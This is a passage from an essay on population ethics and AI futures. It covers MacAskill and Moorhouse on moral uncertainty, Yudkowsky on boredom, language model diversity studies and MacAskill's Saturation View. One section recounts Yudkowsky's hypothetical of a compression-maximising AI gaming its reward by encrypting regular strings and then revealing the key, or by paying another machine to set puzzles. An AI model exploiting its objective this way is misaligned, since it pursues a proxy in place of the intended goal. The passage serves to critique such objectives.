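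It is also doubtful that this proposal is easygoing. Once the population is large enough, the score depends almost entirely on average wellbeing. If the best feasible minds would be ten times as happy as people in common-sense utopia, common-sense utopia can't score above 0.1, so the fat tail matters again. One of the variable-value formulas that Tarsney and Thomas discuss would let a defender add a ceiling on average wellbeing.

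The same reader thought separate aggregation was less plausible than joint, because it is hard to say which units to add up. If the units are whole lives, a happy life with an occasional headache counts as good, so a universe of such lives has a bad total of zero. If the units are moments, every headache adds to the bad total, and across 10²² stars the headaches could cancel out the whole value of the future. Joint aggregation gives the same answer for lives and moments, as long as the headaches have the same weight in both.

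Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the easygoing views as a narrow slice of the possible ones, but the number of branches on the tree doesn't show how likely each branch is to be correct. Someone who finds common-sense utopia obviously close to ideal may be more confident in that judgement than in any principle about stochastic dominance or scale tipping. Every view on the tree has a consequence most people would find hard to accept, and the linear views lead to the fanatical gamble.

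A defender can also object that the tree leaves out views worth considering, because it includes only those that place every future on a single scale. Suppose someone can't rank common-sense utopia against a galaxy of blissful minds, and still can't after one more happy person is added to the utopia. She doesn't think the two are equally good, because then the extra person would make the utopia better. If she thinks many futures are incomparable in this way, there may be a wide range of them that no feasible alternative beats. The target would then be broad in one sense, though she could no longer say that common-sense utopia has at least half the value of the best future. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a proof by the philosopher Erik Carlson that some views that leave certain options unranked still allow us to say how many times better one thing is than another.

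### Comparing the stakes between moral views

People who are unsure which view is correct need a way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. They assign the following illustrative values.

| Future | No limits on value | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
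| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is about 0.53, so it is mostly great. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, and nothing in the views requires this. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by a thousand wouldn't change how that view ranks any gamble, but it would change how much the view counts in the average.

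One could instead assume that the views agree about the difference in value between the worst future and extinction, or between the worst future and the best. Another method compares the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit treat bad things the same way, so it is natural to give the worst future the same value on both. The two views with an upper limit agree about good futures, so it is natural to give good futures the same values on both. With the table's figures, the pairwise method makes the best feasible future worth 10,000 on the view without limits and 1 on each of the others.

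We can test these methods on the earlier choice between a safe option, which would probably bring common-sense utopia, and an ambitious one, which has a good chance of bringing eutopia but a 10% chance of bringing dystopia. We assume that eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures, and rescale each average so that the best future is worth 1. The results are as follows.

| What the views agree about | Common-sense utopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
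|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Matching in pairs | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

So the same person, with the same credences, could regard common-sense utopia as mostly great or as almost worthless compared with the best future. The ambitious option could be ten times as good as the safe one, or it could be hundreds of times as bad as getting extinction instead of eutopia.

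Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods that fix the distance between extreme futures, because the methods' results depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under these methods, people should then have divided the weight they gave to the view that value can grow without limit by more than a billion, even in choices that didn't affect distant galaxies.

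They find it more plausible to give each view the same spread of values across possible futures, measured by variance. Under their assumptions, the safe option then comes out slightly ahead. They also take seriously the method of matching views in pairs. Under both methods, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the view without limits than on the others. They tentatively conclude that this view should have the most influence on choices between futures better than extinction, so the combined verdict is fussy too.

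This also affects where people should direct their efforts. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia* argued that protecting a future on course for the optimum does far more good than raising a future from 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to 10⁻⁹. MacAskill accepted this argument if the optimum is achievable because people will come to agree on what is best and pursue it. He rejected it if the optimum is achievable only because value has a low upper limit, since all the value achievable on one theory may be worth much less than a small fraction of the value achievable on another.

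MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention an argument against giving the view without limits so much influence. In it, representatives of each view divide up influence before they know what the universe is like. The representative of the view without limits would care most about universes where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, so she would trade nearly all her influence in a universe like ours for more influence in those. Views with an upper limit would then have almost all the influence in our universe, and on the figures above they give common-sense utopia a score of 0.8.

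## Whether capable minds seek novelty without being told to

Yudkowsky's main example of a fatal omission is a mind without boredom that replays one optimised experience forever. If every capable mind developed a desire for novelty, nobody would have to build one into a powerful machine, and this outcome would never happen. In his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he argued that it could easily happen, because exploring is useful to almost any agent, but only until the agent has found the best thing to do.

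In the essay, Yudkowsky first tries to work out which repetitions people mind. Nobody gets bored with living under the same laws of physics every day. Nor does a scientist who has made a hundred discoveries get so tired of changing her beliefs to fit the evidence that she stops doing it. People want novelty in what they do and learn, but trivial variation isn't enough. Playing one level of a video game forever would be dull, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky roughly defines a novel experience as one that contains something a person can learn and hasn't learned yet.

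The right level isn't obvious, though. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program to which every game looks different. One day it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and sees that it has been repeating the same few steps. Aliens with a different sense of sameness might enjoy what seemed to them endless variety but to us a single game in different colours. Other aliens might look at one day of one human life and feel they had seen them all.

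### Exploring until the best option is known

Mathematicians study exploration with a problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Suppose an agent can play two machines as often as it likes. One pays out 50% of the time and the other 40%, but the agent doesn't know this. It has to try both to find out which is better, and every play on the worse machine costs it a tenth of a payout on average.

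In 1985, the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much of this exploring is unavoidable. Any strategy that does well whatever the odds turn out to be must, over a long run of n plays, choose the worse machine at least about

ln n / d

times on average. Here d measures how easy the machines are to tell apart. If the worse one pays out with probability q and the better one with probability p,

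d = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.5, d is about 0.0201. The agent therefore plays the worse machine about 690 times in a million plays and about 1,030 times in a billion. The worse machine's share of plays falls from 0.07% to 0.0001%, and each doubling of the total adds only about 34 plays of it. Some strategies come close to this minimum, so an efficient agent has no reason to explore more.

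A person would have walked away from both machines long before the billionth play. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but that we now want novelty for its own sake. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would explore only while better methods were worth looking for. As its discoveries became less useful, it would spend less time searching and more time making paperclips by the best method it had found.

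### Worlds that never settle

The calculation is unusually favourable to Yudkowsky because the two machines never change. Suppose instead that a new pair arrives every 10,000 plays. In each pair, one machine pays out 50% of the time and the other 40%, but the agent doesn't know these odds and has to start learning again. By the same formula, it plays the worse machine roughly 460 times per pair, or 4.6% of the time, for as long as the game lasts.

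An agent in a changing world may never stop exploring, but its exploration can still be repetitive. For example, a night watchman who checks the same forty doors every hour gathers new information on each round, yet he may be extremely bored.

The world might also contain an endless supply of problems. One critic of Yudkowsky pointed out that no general method can solve every problem in mathematics, so the machine will always have interesting work to do if some of the unsolved ones matter for making paperclips. A sceptic answered that near-perfect play tends to be simpler than good play. Beginners at a game have few sensible strategies and average players have many, but the best players converge on a few. The video game *Elden Ring* was designed to take even experts many hours, but people have used glitches to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching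 on the spot. An agent can often avoid a hard problem with a similar shortcut. The critic conceded that such a shortcut would make the paperclip machine much less interesting, but thought that intelligent rivals elsewhere in the universe could force it to keep thinking.

Another reply is that information helps with almost any goal. An agent that learns new things is better prepared for situations it can't foresee. It also benefits from thinking about real things, which would count against Yudkowsky's example of a mind with an imaginary friend. The critic who made this argument predicted that a paperclip maximiser's career would fill more interesting books than everything written on Earth so far. It might even produce more of what humans value than all of history has, though far less than a future built on human values. Yudkowsky replied that there might be nobody to see it and would certainly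 be nobody to enjoy it.

Even if the agent running the future were conscious, most of that future could still be repetitive, because an agent has to make each discovery only once. Suppose it makes titanium cubes, and its best method is 99.9% as efficient as physics allows. Across 10²² stars, perfecting the method would add the output of about 10¹⁹ stars, so the agent might run a large research programme for a very long time. But it could do the research around a thousand stars and use the results to make cubes around all the others. Humans also want experiences that are new only to them, as when a child wants to see the sea for herself although billions of people have already seen it.

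The agent would also research only what was useful. That might include a lot of physics, and military strategy if it had rivals, but the agent would have no reason to seek new songs or new friends. Instrumental exploration therefore makes Yudkowsky's example a less realistic description of everything an agent would do, but the example is still fairly accurate about how the agent would use most of its resources.

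### How much novelty people want

In a comment on the essay, Robin Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky was describing his own boredom and not everyone's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. When they do want something new, such as a new car every year or a promotion every two years, he thought they wanted it as a sign of status and didn't expect to learn anything from it.

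Yudkowsky asked whether these people eat the same food every day and watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. He thought their lives looked repetitive only because Hanson was viewing them in so little detail.

Other readers continued the argument with examples from video games. Some people happily play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others always need the next big adventure game. Perhaps the loyal players notice finer details, and racing against friends makes each race different. O'Brien's *Enjoy It Again* (2019), a psychology paper, offers some support for this, concluding that repeated experiences are less repetitive than people think. But one reader objected that if watching the same film twice counts as novelty, we need another word for what Yudkowsky had in mind. The objection is fair, because if we can always find something new in whatever people enjoy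 repeating, the claim that they value novelty can't be wrong, and a machine could learn very little from it about what to provide.

If Hanson is right, a future could contain much less novelty than Yudkowsky would like and still suit most people. Constantly giving everyone new challenges might waste resources that the *Mario Kart* players would rather use to live longer. But Hanson's contented winners still have new opponents, new gossip and children who grow up. He doubts that people need as much novelty as Yudkowsky thinks, which gives us little reason to accept a future where a single moment is replayed forever.

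### Interest as progress in compression

If novelty had a simple core, a programmer could write it down, and unrelated minds would be more likely to share it. The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed such a core. An agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Something is interesting while the agent is learning to compress it better. If L is the number of bits the agent needs to describe all its observations, the interest it gets from a period of learning is

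I = L(before) − L(after).

An astronomer who records a planet's position on 1,000 nights, using 20 bits each time, needs 20,000 bits. If she then discovers a rule for its orbit that takes 500 bits to state and leaves errors that take 2 bits a night to record, she needs only 2,500 bits. The discovery scores 17,500, the number of bits saved. Going over the same rule the next day saves no more bits, so it scores nothing.

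Schmidhuber's formula gets several difficult cases right. A dark room is boring because its description is already as short as it can be. A screen of random static is boring because its description is long and no amount of study will shorten it. A mind that counts upwards forever makes no progress after it has grasped the pattern, and neither does one playing the video game that only changes its colours. Yudkowsky's own definition, something learnable that a person hasn't learned yet, is close to the formula put into words.

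Schmidhuber also thinks that any intelligent system with goals should want to compress its past, because short explanations usually help it predict the future. But he recommends building curiosity in, because a machine with limited computing power that rarely receives any other reward might take far too long to discover that curiosity is useful.

Real minds can't calculate the value of every possible discovery, so a direct desire to learn is a useful shortcut. This may be a better reason to expect curious machines than anything in the bandit problem. Humans seem to have evolved this shortcut, and perhaps other animals have too, since Wu and colleagues (2022) found that macaques pay most attention to moderately surprising information. Training might produce the same shortcut in a machine without anyone planning it. But macaques are our relatives, so the finding is weak evidence about minds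 with a different origin. And if engineers have to build in curiosity on purpose, they are telling the machine to seek novelty, which the argument was meant to show is unnecessary.

### A machine that makes its own puzzles

At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber presented gains in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, since pursuing them would lead the AI to do science and make art. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky describes objecting from the audience that the AI could get these gains by building a device that encrypts a long, perfectly regular string of digits with a random secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

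Suppose the string is a million zeros. Once the device encrypts it, the string looks like random static, and the AI needs about a million bits to store it. With the key, which might be 256 bits long, the AI can replace the record with the short description "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". That saves more than 999,000 bits, over fifty times what the astronomer saved by discovering the orbit. The device can then pick a new key and start again, as often as the AI likes.

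If Schmidhuber forbade the AI to make puzzles for itself, the ban might also cover crosswords and detective novels, which people make and enjoy. Yudkowsky adds that if designers penalise one bad solution, the one the machine ranks next will often be similar, such as paying another machine to set the puzzles.

One reader of this exchange still thought that progress in compression was valuable in itself, though less so than other things, which seems reasonable. The encrypted zeros show that the formula is a bad thing to maximise, but it may still be a good description of what interests people in ordinary life, where they don't get a constant supply of new secrets. It is a proxy that fails at the extremes. Even in ordinary life it leaves things out. Schmidhuber says it isn't meant to explain why a hot bath feels wonderful on a cold day, or why someone loves the song that was playing during her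 first kiss.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews the other main formulas researchers have tried. An agent that seeks whatever it has seen least often ends up visiting everything equally, and its learning stalls. An agent that seeks whatever it predicts worst gets stuck watching television static. Measures of learning avoid both problems, but they can be calculated only after the agent has done the work, and it has to decide where to look beforehand.

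Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the time since the last one grows, and they find the same trend in experiments with three very simple computing systems. This gives a curious agent a reason to abandon a subject that has stopped yielding discoveries. The result concerns a fixed body of data, so it doesn't show that a whole universe would run out of discoveries, but it fits Yudkowsky's picture of an explorer that gradually gives up.

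Herrmann and Schmidhuber also discuss asking a language model what people would find interesting, a method that needs no formula and has worked in practice. They worry that what interests people may not be what helps a machine learn. That is hardly a drawback for anyone who wants the future to contain the kind of novelty people value. The method's success suggests that novelty may be easier to learn from examples than to define.

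### Similar answers from language models

Language models give some evidence about whether variety comes automatically with ability. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a self-help page, and had 25 models answer each request 50 times, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. They used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

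In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced exactly the same motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey". A method of choosing words meant to increase diversity helped only a little, and 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers ought to be. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two mottos for the same page have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study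 did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% and a weaver in only 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors. The weaver was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many rarer images also appeared, such as a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither group gave people the same task, and it isn't unusual for people to write "time is a river".

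This is also hard to treat as evidence about boredom, because each of the 50 answers came from a fresh start, with no memory of the other 49. A person who forgot every conversation as soon as it ended might also tell the same joke 50 times without getting tired of it. The experiment measures how varied a model's answers are, but the model has no way to detect that it is repeating itself.

### How training narrows the answers

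Part of the sameness seems to come from training models on people's preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) compared models that had only learned to imitate good answers with models that were also trained on human ratings. The second group handled unfamiliar requests better, but their answers were much less diverse.

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when another answer is equally good. In their mathematical model, training then raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results. Suppose a model describes time as a river 80% of the time and as a glacier the other 20%. If the power is 3, the river's share rises to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%, and the glacier's falls to 1.5%,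 even if raters think both metaphors are equally good.

The model can still produce the rarer answers. Zhang and colleagues recovered them by asking for several answers at once and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, and they criticise the view that only changes to training could solve the problem. Training can help too. Diverse Preference Optimization rewards good answers that are rare and penalises poor ones that are common, and its developers report more varied stories without a loss of quality.

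This fits Yudkowsky's view that variety doesn't arise automatically. Developers wanted helpful answers and trained models on a proxy for helpfulness, which unintentionally made the answers less varied. But the loss was partial, researchers noticed it, and adding a sentence to the prompt recovered much of it. That is closer to the mild, correctable errors that Grace expects from systems that learn values than to the mind that replays one moment forever.

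### Models talking to each other

A model can detect repetition when it has the earlier conversation in front of it. In 2025, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced, talk to each other freely. According to the system card, the company's report on the model's behaviour and safety, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100% of the conversations. They then thanked each other at length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with phrases in Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

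Two people free to discuss anything would probably have changed the subject. The copies were free to do so at any point and were capable of discussing other things, but they didn't. Ability and memory together were not enough to make them keep seeking novelty.

Still, this isn't good evidence that the model valued repetition. Each copy had learned to be warm and agreeable, so each may have amplified the other's tone until there was little left to say. We also don't know whether either copy experienced anything. And the arguments about instrumental curiosity concern agents that need information to reach a goal, while these copies had nothing to gain by exploring. A more revealing test would give an agent such a goal, a long memory and plenty of spare time, let it find the best available method, and see whether it ever tried anything else.

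## Whether the best future must contain many kinds of lives

If capable minds don't have to seek novelty, a very happy civilisation could consist entirely of copies of a single life, and nobody living there would mind. To ask whether anything would be lost, MacAskill compares two imaginary worlds in *The Saturation View*, the Forethought draft that grew out of his work with Tarsney. Variety has a vast number of people who all lead very good lives but differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements. The best of these lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history.

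MacAskill thinks Variety is better. Almost every established theory for comparing populations either ranks Homogeneity higher or can't rank the two, because total wellbeing, average wellbeing and equality are all higher in Homogeneity. Two widely accepted principles, Pareto and Anonymity, are enough to prove that Homogeneity is better. According to Pareto, one world is better than another with the same people if everyone is at least as well off in it and somebody is better off. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing.

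Suppose Variety contains three people, with wellbeing levels of 8, 9 and 10. If we raise the first two to 10 without changing the kinds of lives they lead, the new world is better than Variety by Pareto. Homogeneity also has three people at 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the new world, and therefore better than Variety. All the variety disappears in the step that uses Anonymity, which depends only on how well off people are. Someone who values variety can reject that step and accept the rest of the proof.

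No society has yet faced such a clear choice, and past attempts to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off. Digital minds could change this, because a civilisation could search for the mind that gets the most wellbeing out of each unit of resources, then copy it perfectly as often as it liked. On most theories, that would be the best use of a fixed stock of resources. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

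A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why there should be only one best kind of mind. If several kinds were tied, a total utilitarian could mix them, but she would have no reason to. If one kind produced even slightly more wellbeing from the same resources, say 100 units when every other kind produced 99.9, she would make only that kind.

Another reader doubted that Homogeneity could exist as MacAskill describes it. The best-off person in Variety presumably has friends who are unlike her, but those friends don't exist in Homogeneity, so her copies must either imagine them or have only one another for company. On preference-satisfaction and objective-list theories, imaginary friends would make the copies' lives much worse, and living only among copies might be too dull to make them happy. A commenter on MacAskill's replies to critics of the Forethought draft suggested that a civilisation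 would then have to copy whole communities, or perhaps an improved Earth, and that a universe of identical Earths isn't obviously worse than a more varied one. This makes the monoculture much less bleak, but it doesn't help a hedonist, for whom an imaginary friend is as good as a real one, or anyone who still objects to the trillionth identical Earth.

### Reasons to value variety

MacAskill asks us to imagine a wonderful moment, such as a flash of creative insight, that is better than anything humans have felt so far. Suppose another moment is slightly better and takes the same resources to produce. A civilisation that aimed only to maximise wellbeing would repeat the second moment almost endlessly, and nobody would ever have the flash of insight. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss.

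He connects this reaction with the principle of plenitude, which he traces to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. According to this principle, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create many worthwhile forms of life and not just the best one. But such a God has unlimited resources, so creating a beetle doesn't use up anything that could have gone into another angel. A civilisation with limited resources has to give up some better lives to get more varied ones, and it can't use the principle to decide how many to give up.

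Many goods also seem most valuable the first time. Michelangelo's *David* matters more than its replicas, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that the same may be true of experiences. But people admire the first polar expedition partly because it was harder and more dangerous than later ones. To set those factors aside, a reader of the Forethought draft's summary imagined a polar bear that happens to walk a route no bear has walked before, with no effect on its wellbeing. The reader didn't care at all that the route was new.

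MacAskill also argues from what people want within a single life. He thinks most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over the best one repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. Some utilitarians judge a world by imagining that one person lives through every life in it. Anyone who judges worlds this way and wants variety in their own life has a reason to want it across people's lives too.

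But a person remembers her earlier experiences, so each new one can build on them or contrast with them, whereas the people in Homogeneity don't remember one another's lives. A closer comparison would be someone who forgets each experience before the next begins. She might sensibly choose the best one every time, since she would never notice the repetition.

Critics have other explanations for why Variety seems better. Variety helps people learn and explore, and it's usually pleasant, so we may value it out of habit even when it does no good. One reader argued that people count boredom twice. The copies in the thought experiment are extremely well off by assumption, so their wellbeing already accounts for any boredom, but we can't really imagine this and mark the world down again. We may also prefer variety as a hedge, because we aren't sure what is valuable. MacAskill agrees that variety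 is useful and that hedging is sometimes wise, but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for both. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that people can make such allowances accurately. The same doubt applies to critics who report that the intuition vanishes once they hold wellbeing fixed.

### How many people want a varied life

Psychologists have asked people a question similar to MacAskill's about a single life. In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), Oishi and Westgate define such a life as one with a variety of interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. According to *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, a paper on entertainment, they contrast it with a happy life of comfort, joy and security, and a meaningful life of purpose and coherence.

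In an earlier study, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked 3,728 people in nine countries whether they would choose a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life if they could have only one. According to Scientific American, between 49.7% and 69.9% of people in each country chose the happy life, and between 14.2% and 38.5% chose the meaningful one. The psychologically rich life came last overall, with shares from 6.7% in Singapore to 16.8% in Germany. The British Psychological Society reports that when people could instead pick features of their ideal life from a list, they chose features of all three kinds of life.

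The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans how their lives would have been different if they could undo their biggest regret. About 28% said their lives would have been psychologically richer, according to mindbodygreen. Asking about regret may reveal wishes that people don't express when they have to pick one kind of life, but people may also imagine the adventures they missed as better than they would have been.

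The happy life on offer was an ordinary one, which presumably already included some variety, such as changing seasons, growing children and the occasional holiday. So although few people seem to put variety first, these results don't show how many would give it up for one perfect moment on repeat. Some of those who chose happiness may also have been avoiding grief, not variety. Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, surveyed 158 people and then 435 more, and found that grief was one of the emotions that marked a psychologically rich life in both groups. Kashdan, who studies curiosity and says he wanted the idea to be right, thinks in *Psychological Richness* that psychologists were too quick to accept the rich life as a third kind of good life.

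Because people want different kinds of lives, a society that let everyone choose would contain comfortable, devoted and adventurous ones, even if hardly anyone cared about variety for its own sake.

### One experience or two

A more radical reason to doubt the value of a monoculture is that its copies might all share one experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, a trillion perfect copies of a blissful mind contain no more bliss than one.

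Bostrom argues for Duplication. Suppose somebody plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Unification, the copy would add no pain, so nobody could object to the copying on the grounds that it causes suffering. The universe may also be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that we can't cause any pain or pleasure, since every experience we might cause would exist anyway. It might even imply that a person's brain stops producing experiences when it enters a state that some brain in a distant galaxy has already been in.

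Unification also fails to explain why people want variety. MacAskill points out that it gives no value to an exact copy of a life but full value to a copy in which one object in the background is a different shade. The best future would then consist of an enormous number of almost identical lives.

A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* wondered whether we are reluctant to count copies in full for an ethical reason. Two identical experiences might both exist, but together be worth less than twice as much as one. MacAskill's theory develops this idea.

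### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it. The first few experiences in an area make it much brighter, later ones add less and less, and its brightness can never exceed a certain maximum. The value of a world's good experiences is the total brightness of the wheel.

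More exactly, each experience has a type t, which is what it is like, and a level of wellbeing u. Two experiences can have the same type but different levels of wellbeing. The intensity at a point s is the sum of the wellbeing of all good experiences, each multiplied by a weight σ that is 1 at the experience's own point and falls to 0 with distance:

I(s) = Σ uᵢ σ(tᵢ, s).

A saturation function φ turns intensity into brightness. It rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens as it rises. If C(s) is the most value that the point s can contribute, the total value of the good experiences is

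V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) ds,

where the integral adds up the contributions of all the points. By default, MacAskill calculates the value of bad experiences separately in the same way and subtracts it.

He illustrates the view with a simplified model, a three-by-three grid. The eight outer squares are types of experience that matter a lot to the person having them, and the central square is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in an outer square divides its wellbeing equally among its own square and all the squares that touch it, including diagonally. The saturation function is x / (1 + x). A type in the middle of one side reaches six squares, so a monoculture of that type has a value below 6, while the value of a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9.

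Variety matters much more when there is more wellbeing. Suppose a monoculture in the middle of one side has 60 units of wellbeing, 10 in each of its six squares. It is worth about 5.5, while the same 60 units divided equally among the four corner types are worth 7.6. With only 0.6 units, variety hardly matters, because the monoculture is worth 0.545 and the four types are worth 0.554.

In this model, a monoculture can get almost two-thirds of the best possible value, which would make it mostly great. MacAskill says the model is unrealistic here. He thinks the full theory would need at least trillions of trillions of squares, with each experience lighting up only a tiny part of the grid.

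He hopes the theory will also solve older problems, and he counts this as a reason to value variety. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of excellent lives. In the nine-square model, barely good experiences light up only the central square, so their total value can never exceed 1. The ceiling on value also rules out the fanatical gambles that linear views recommend.

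But this solution to the Repugnant Conclusion assumes that barely good experiences can't be very varied. One reader called that assumption ad hoc, since barely good experiences could just as easily be more varied than excellent ones. MacAskill replies that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good versions, and that his theory is meant to count only variety worth having. Another reader pointed out that a life could mix ecstasy with agony and end up barely worth living, and that such lives could vary without limit. MacAskill leans towards applying the theory to experiences instead of whole lives. He accepts that enough of these mixed lives could then be better than a smaller number of excellent lives, and he doesn't find that repugnant.

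### When variety makes the target narrow

Grace doubts that Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom shows much about fragility, because it doesn't seem very hard to specify something better. MacAskill replies that if the Saturation View is roughly right, eutopia is "a very narrow target". On that view, a future could be full of joyful and very different lives, all inspired by human ones, and still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value because it contained no alien or inhuman forms of life.

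A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose there are M equally important types of experience that don't overlap, and a civilisation spreads a total wellbeing of W evenly over m of them. Each of those types gets W/m units. With the saturation function x / (1 + x), the total value is

m × (W/m) / (1 + W/m) = mW / (W + m).

The civilisation would do best to spread the same total wellbeing over all M types, which gives MW / (W + M). The table shows what share of this maximum the civilisation achieves if there are a million types.

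| Total wellbeing W | One type | 1,000 types | 500,000 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 67% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |

A civilisation with 10 units of wellbeing can ignore 99.9% of the types and lose almost nothing, but one with a million units would lose almost everything. To get at least half of the best achievable value, a civilisation has to cover about 1,000 types if it has 1,000 units, a third of all types if it has a million, and nearly half if it has far more. Variety therefore narrows the target only if the future is large compared with the amount of wellbeing that saturates a type.

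Nobody knows what that amount is. MacAskill prefers a version in which copies count almost fully until there are a great many of them. As an illustration, he supposes that it takes 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to the limit for a type. If a hundred billion people lived around each of the 10²² stars that humanity might reach, there would be 10³³ people. Even if they all lived the same life, one generation would lose only about 0.1% of the value it could have had. After a hundred million generations, there would have been 10⁴¹ copies of that life, and if there are enough other types, this monoculture would have achieved only about 0.001% of the value it could have. On this theory, how close a monoculture comes to the best possible future depends on how many people ever live in it.

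The result also depends on how we count the types. Suppose there are a million types of life, of which 1,000 are inspired by human lives and 999,000 are inhuman. A large future with only human-inspired lives then achieves almost none of the possible value. But if we group the inhuman forms into 500 broad types, the human-inspired types are two-thirds of the total, and a future that covers them evenly is mostly great however large it becomes.

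MacAskill says that, for now, we should treat types and the distances between them as whatever mathematical structures produce the right moral verdicts. So nobody can measure how much of the space of types human-inspired lives take up. To show that they take up very little, he has to persuade people that the missing lives would be worth having, and it is hard to have intuitions about beings so unlike us. A newsletter reader raised the same difficulty about ordinary lives. If we copied a life that already included friendship, scholarship, sport and art, we would still be missing the life of a monk-like artist who makes only one kind of painting. That omission hardly matters if we divide the types broadly, and if we divide them finely enough for it to matter, the additional types may just be permutations of the same activities.

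The theory also makes the target narrow for a second reason, unrelated to uniformity. It puts separate limits on good and bad, so it has the same problem as the separate aggregation that Moorhouse and MacAskill call fussy. A large and perfectly varied civilisation could therefore miss the target by tolerating a little of every kind of suffering.

Whether likely futures would be varied enough is a separate question. Free people might choose many different kinds of lives, or they might all discover the same few best experiences and settle on those. They could try to prevent that loss by agreement.

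### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better than Variety. To turn Homogeneity into Variety, we would have to make someone's life worse without making anyone else's better. We could tell that person that the universe would be more varied, but, he writes, "absolutely no one benefits from this variety". He cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

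MacAskill answers that the value of variety lies in the pattern of a whole world, not in any one person's wellbeing. If the Pareto principle rules out this kind of value, it also rules out the idea that art, knowledge or nature has value beyond its effect on people's wellbeing. This is true, but Thornley can accept it, as many people who care only about wellbeing already do.

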